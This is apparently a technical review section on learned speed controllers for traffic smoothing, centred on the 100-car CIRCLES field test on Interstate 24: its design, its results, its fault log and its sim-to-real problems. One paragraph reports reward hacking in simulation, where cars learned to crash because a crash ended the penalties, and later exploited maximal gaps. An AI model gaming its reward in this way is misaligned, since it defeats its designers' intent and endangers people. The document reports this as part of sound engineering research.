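Massow and colleagues' controller uses model predictive control, not a trained policy. Tests of learned platoon control on real hardware have been much smaller in scale, for example Delgado and colleagues' laboratory test with three 4 kg vehicles.

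### Learned speed control on Interstate 24

The largest road test of a learned speed controller took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. The CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour to smooth stop-and-go waves. The cars usually had human-driven vehicles between them. They were not a platoon, because each car exchanged data only with a central server and had no radio link to the others.

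In an earlier, smaller test of the idea, 21 people drove around a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed, and then one car switched to a hand-written controller. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), who trained the Interstate 24 policy, report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that speed variance fell by 50 to 80% and fuel use by 20 to 40%.

On the highway, the server estimated traffic speeds ahead from the cars' own reports and from a commercial data feed, which arrived about three minutes late and averaged speeds over stretches of roughly half a mile. It sent each car a target speed. The learned policy, a neural network on board, then chose the ACC's speed and gap settings. The gap setting had three levels, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s. An onboard computer entered the choices electronically, as if the driver had pressed the buttons on the steering wheel.

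The policy acted through the car's factory ACC, which measured the distance to the car ahead with its own radar and controlled braking. The policy received only a yes-or-no signal for whether a vehicle was within about 80 m, not the distance itself. The software also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

On the Toyotas in the fleet, Lee and colleagues let the controller command acceleration directly. A direct command overrides the car's own, including those from its safety systems, so the researchers have to supply their own protection. For 97 of the 100 cars, they used the factory ACC instead because it kept the manufacturer's protection in place and worked on more makes of car, though it gave the policy less control. The experiment therefore did not test whether a neural network can keep a safe gap by itself.

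Crashes in simulation while training the direct version had already shown why protection matters. At first, the reward penalised only fuel use and harsh acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. Cars still crashed after the researchers added a penalty for gaps outside a set range. The crashes stopped in the third version, which also counted the fuel used by 24 human-driven cars behind and looked further ahead. But the policy then kept the longest gap allowed until the researchers added a small penalty on distance.

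A separate failsafe rule applied full braking in simulation when a cautious estimate of the time to collision fell below 6 s. The estimate raises the car's own speed by about 13% plus 1 m/s, so the rule also works when both cars drive at the same speed. When both drive at 30 m/s, it requires a gap of 30 m, which is a time headway of 1 s.

In simulation, the network trained for congestion cut the average speed in free-flowing traffic from 72 to 52 mph, so the final policy switched to a second network above 60 mph.

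### What the highway data showed

In simulations before the test, fuel economy rose by 9.1% in one congested scenario where the policy controlled 4% of cars. The simulated traffic followed speeds recorded during a real Interstate 24 drive in a single lane, with human drivers represented by IDM.

The field test could not confirm this figure directly, because nobody can know how traffic would have moved that morning without the 100 cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple before-and-after comparison. Jang and colleagues instead used 276 roadside cameras to track every vehicle on 4.2 miles of the highway, and compared vehicles close behind one of the 100 cars with those further back.

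Vehicles closer behind a project car had less variable speeds and used less fuel. For vehicles travelling below 23 m/s on the Friday, the researchers measured the joint spread of speed and acceleration with the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a project car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind, which means the spread was about 16% smaller in area for the closer group.

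Smoothing would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. In dense, slow traffic, vehicles are closer together, so the next project car is fewer metres ahead even if the share of such cars stays the same. The group close behind a project car would therefore contain more slow traffic, whatever the policy did. The average speed was lower in that group, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the policy opening gaps. They also measure fuel use per unit of time, and a slow car can burn less per second while burning more per mile.

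The share of controlled cars was probably lower than in the simulations. About 1% of the data recorded over the whole week came from project cars, although that figure includes both directions of traffic and hours when few project cars were driving.

Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They report speed, acceleration and fuel use but not gaps or near misses, so the test provides more evidence about traffic flow than about safety.

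Later work has used the same highway without the 100 cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reconstructs more than 500,000 vehicle paths from the camera data to estimate how much smoothing could reduce emissions, rather than to measure what a controller achieved. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that sets the speed limits shown to drivers but does not control any car.

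### Faults that simulation had not shown

Jang and colleagues published a day-by-day log of the test week. Most of the faults were in the systems around the network.

| Day | Cars | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 on factory ACC, 5 on the learned policy | ACC responded late to new settings; server sent only default speeds; unreliable detection of driving direction; speed setting jumped to 59 mph at a full stop |
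| Tuesday | 8 on the learned policy; bad weather kept the rest off the road | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 on the learned policy | Some eastbound cars registered as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 on the learned policy | Server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 on the learned policy | None listed |

With a speed setting of 59 mph in a stationary queue, the factory ACC should still hold its gap, because the setting is only an upper limit while another car is ahead. The same fault could have caused a crash if the policy had commanded the car's speed directly. The analysis of speed and fuel pools data from Wednesday to Friday, so it includes a day when the server often failed to respond.

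### From simulation to the road

Many simulations assume that a car carries out commands without delay, including the one Jang and colleagues used to train their direct-acceleration policy. For the version that used factory ACC, they needed a model of how ACC responds to its settings. They fitted one to a Nissan Leaf and assumed it was good enough for the other cars in the fleet. On the first day, the first fault they listed was the ACC's late response.

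Delay also partly explains why Massow and colleagues' previous controller, which had worked in simulation, erred by up to 2 m on real cars, most of a 3 m gap. It relied on maps of each car's acceleration and coped badly with drivetrain delays that the maps left out. The new controller uses a simple prediction model and the manufacturer's data on engine torque. Although Massow and colleagues also tuned their simulator to the test cars, disturbances grew faster on the road than in simulation under all four of their spacing rules.

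The policy on Interstate 24 needed the car's acceleration, which the researchers calculated from speed readings 0.1 s apart instead of reading it from the car's data network. This calculation amplifies sensor noise. An error of 0.1 m/s in one speed reading becomes an error of 1 m/s² in acceleration, which is 40% of the largest acceleration allowed in Chu and colleagues' benchmark. Averaging the last four acceleration values cuts the error to 0.25 m/s² but adds delay, because the average describes the car's motion about 0.2 s earlier.

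GPS noise also made the software misjudge the car's direction. The policy was meant to run only on the westbound side, which heads north-west, so the software checked whether the car's latitude was rising. When the car was stopped in traffic, small GPS errors made its latitude appear to fall. The final version compared the car's last ten positions with a map of the road and took a majority vote to determine its direction.

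A hybrid in Gunter and colleagues' tests slowed down well but accelerated weakly. Their model treats acceleration and deceleration the same way, and its prediction of the hybrid's gap was off by 9.5 m after sudden speed changes. On Interstate 24, the three makes of car supplied different data and accepted different commands, which is one reason the policy could not use the distance to the car ahead.

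Training can prepare a policy for such differences. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) simulates a car with a learned controller in a short platoon and varies the car's mass, air drag, engine torque, engine inertia and tyre grip. This covers only the differences the researchers chose to vary, which do not include server delays.

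Unequal brakes matter most in an emergency stop, which the ACC tests did not include. The largest speed dip in Gunter and colleagues' tests was 8.9 m/s, and in the two-car tests the lead driver produced the dip by changing the cruise-control setting. Vegamoor and colleagues' evidence on emergency braking with unequal brakes, for example, comes from simulation.

A gap long enough to absorb a traffic wave is also long enough for another car to cut in. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a related policy controlling 4% of cars. It saved more than 15% of fuel in traffic with many waves. When they let human drivers change lanes into the gaps, the policy smoothed the waves less, but more vehicles got through because the gaps were filled.

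A cut-in also makes the measured gap drop suddenly, and a controller that reacts to the new value at once brakes hard even when there is no danger. The factory ACC handled this on most of the Interstate 24 cars. For direct acceleration control, Lee and colleagues added a rule that blends each new command with the previous one:

new command = α × previous command + (1 − α) × what the controller asks for

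If the car is at constant speed, α is 0.9 and the controller suddenly asks for braking at 2 m/s², the first command is only 0.2 m/s² of braking. The command reaches 1.3 m/s² after ten steps, or 1 s. In the researchers' example, a car cut in 65 m ahead, and the rule stayed active for 2.9 s and removed most of the jolt.

The same smoothing would be dangerous if the other car cut in at 10 m, where the first second of braking matters most. The rule therefore applies only when the time to collision or the time headway indicates no threat, and α shrinks as the situation becomes more critical. The blending relies entirely on the underlying controller to keep the car safe.
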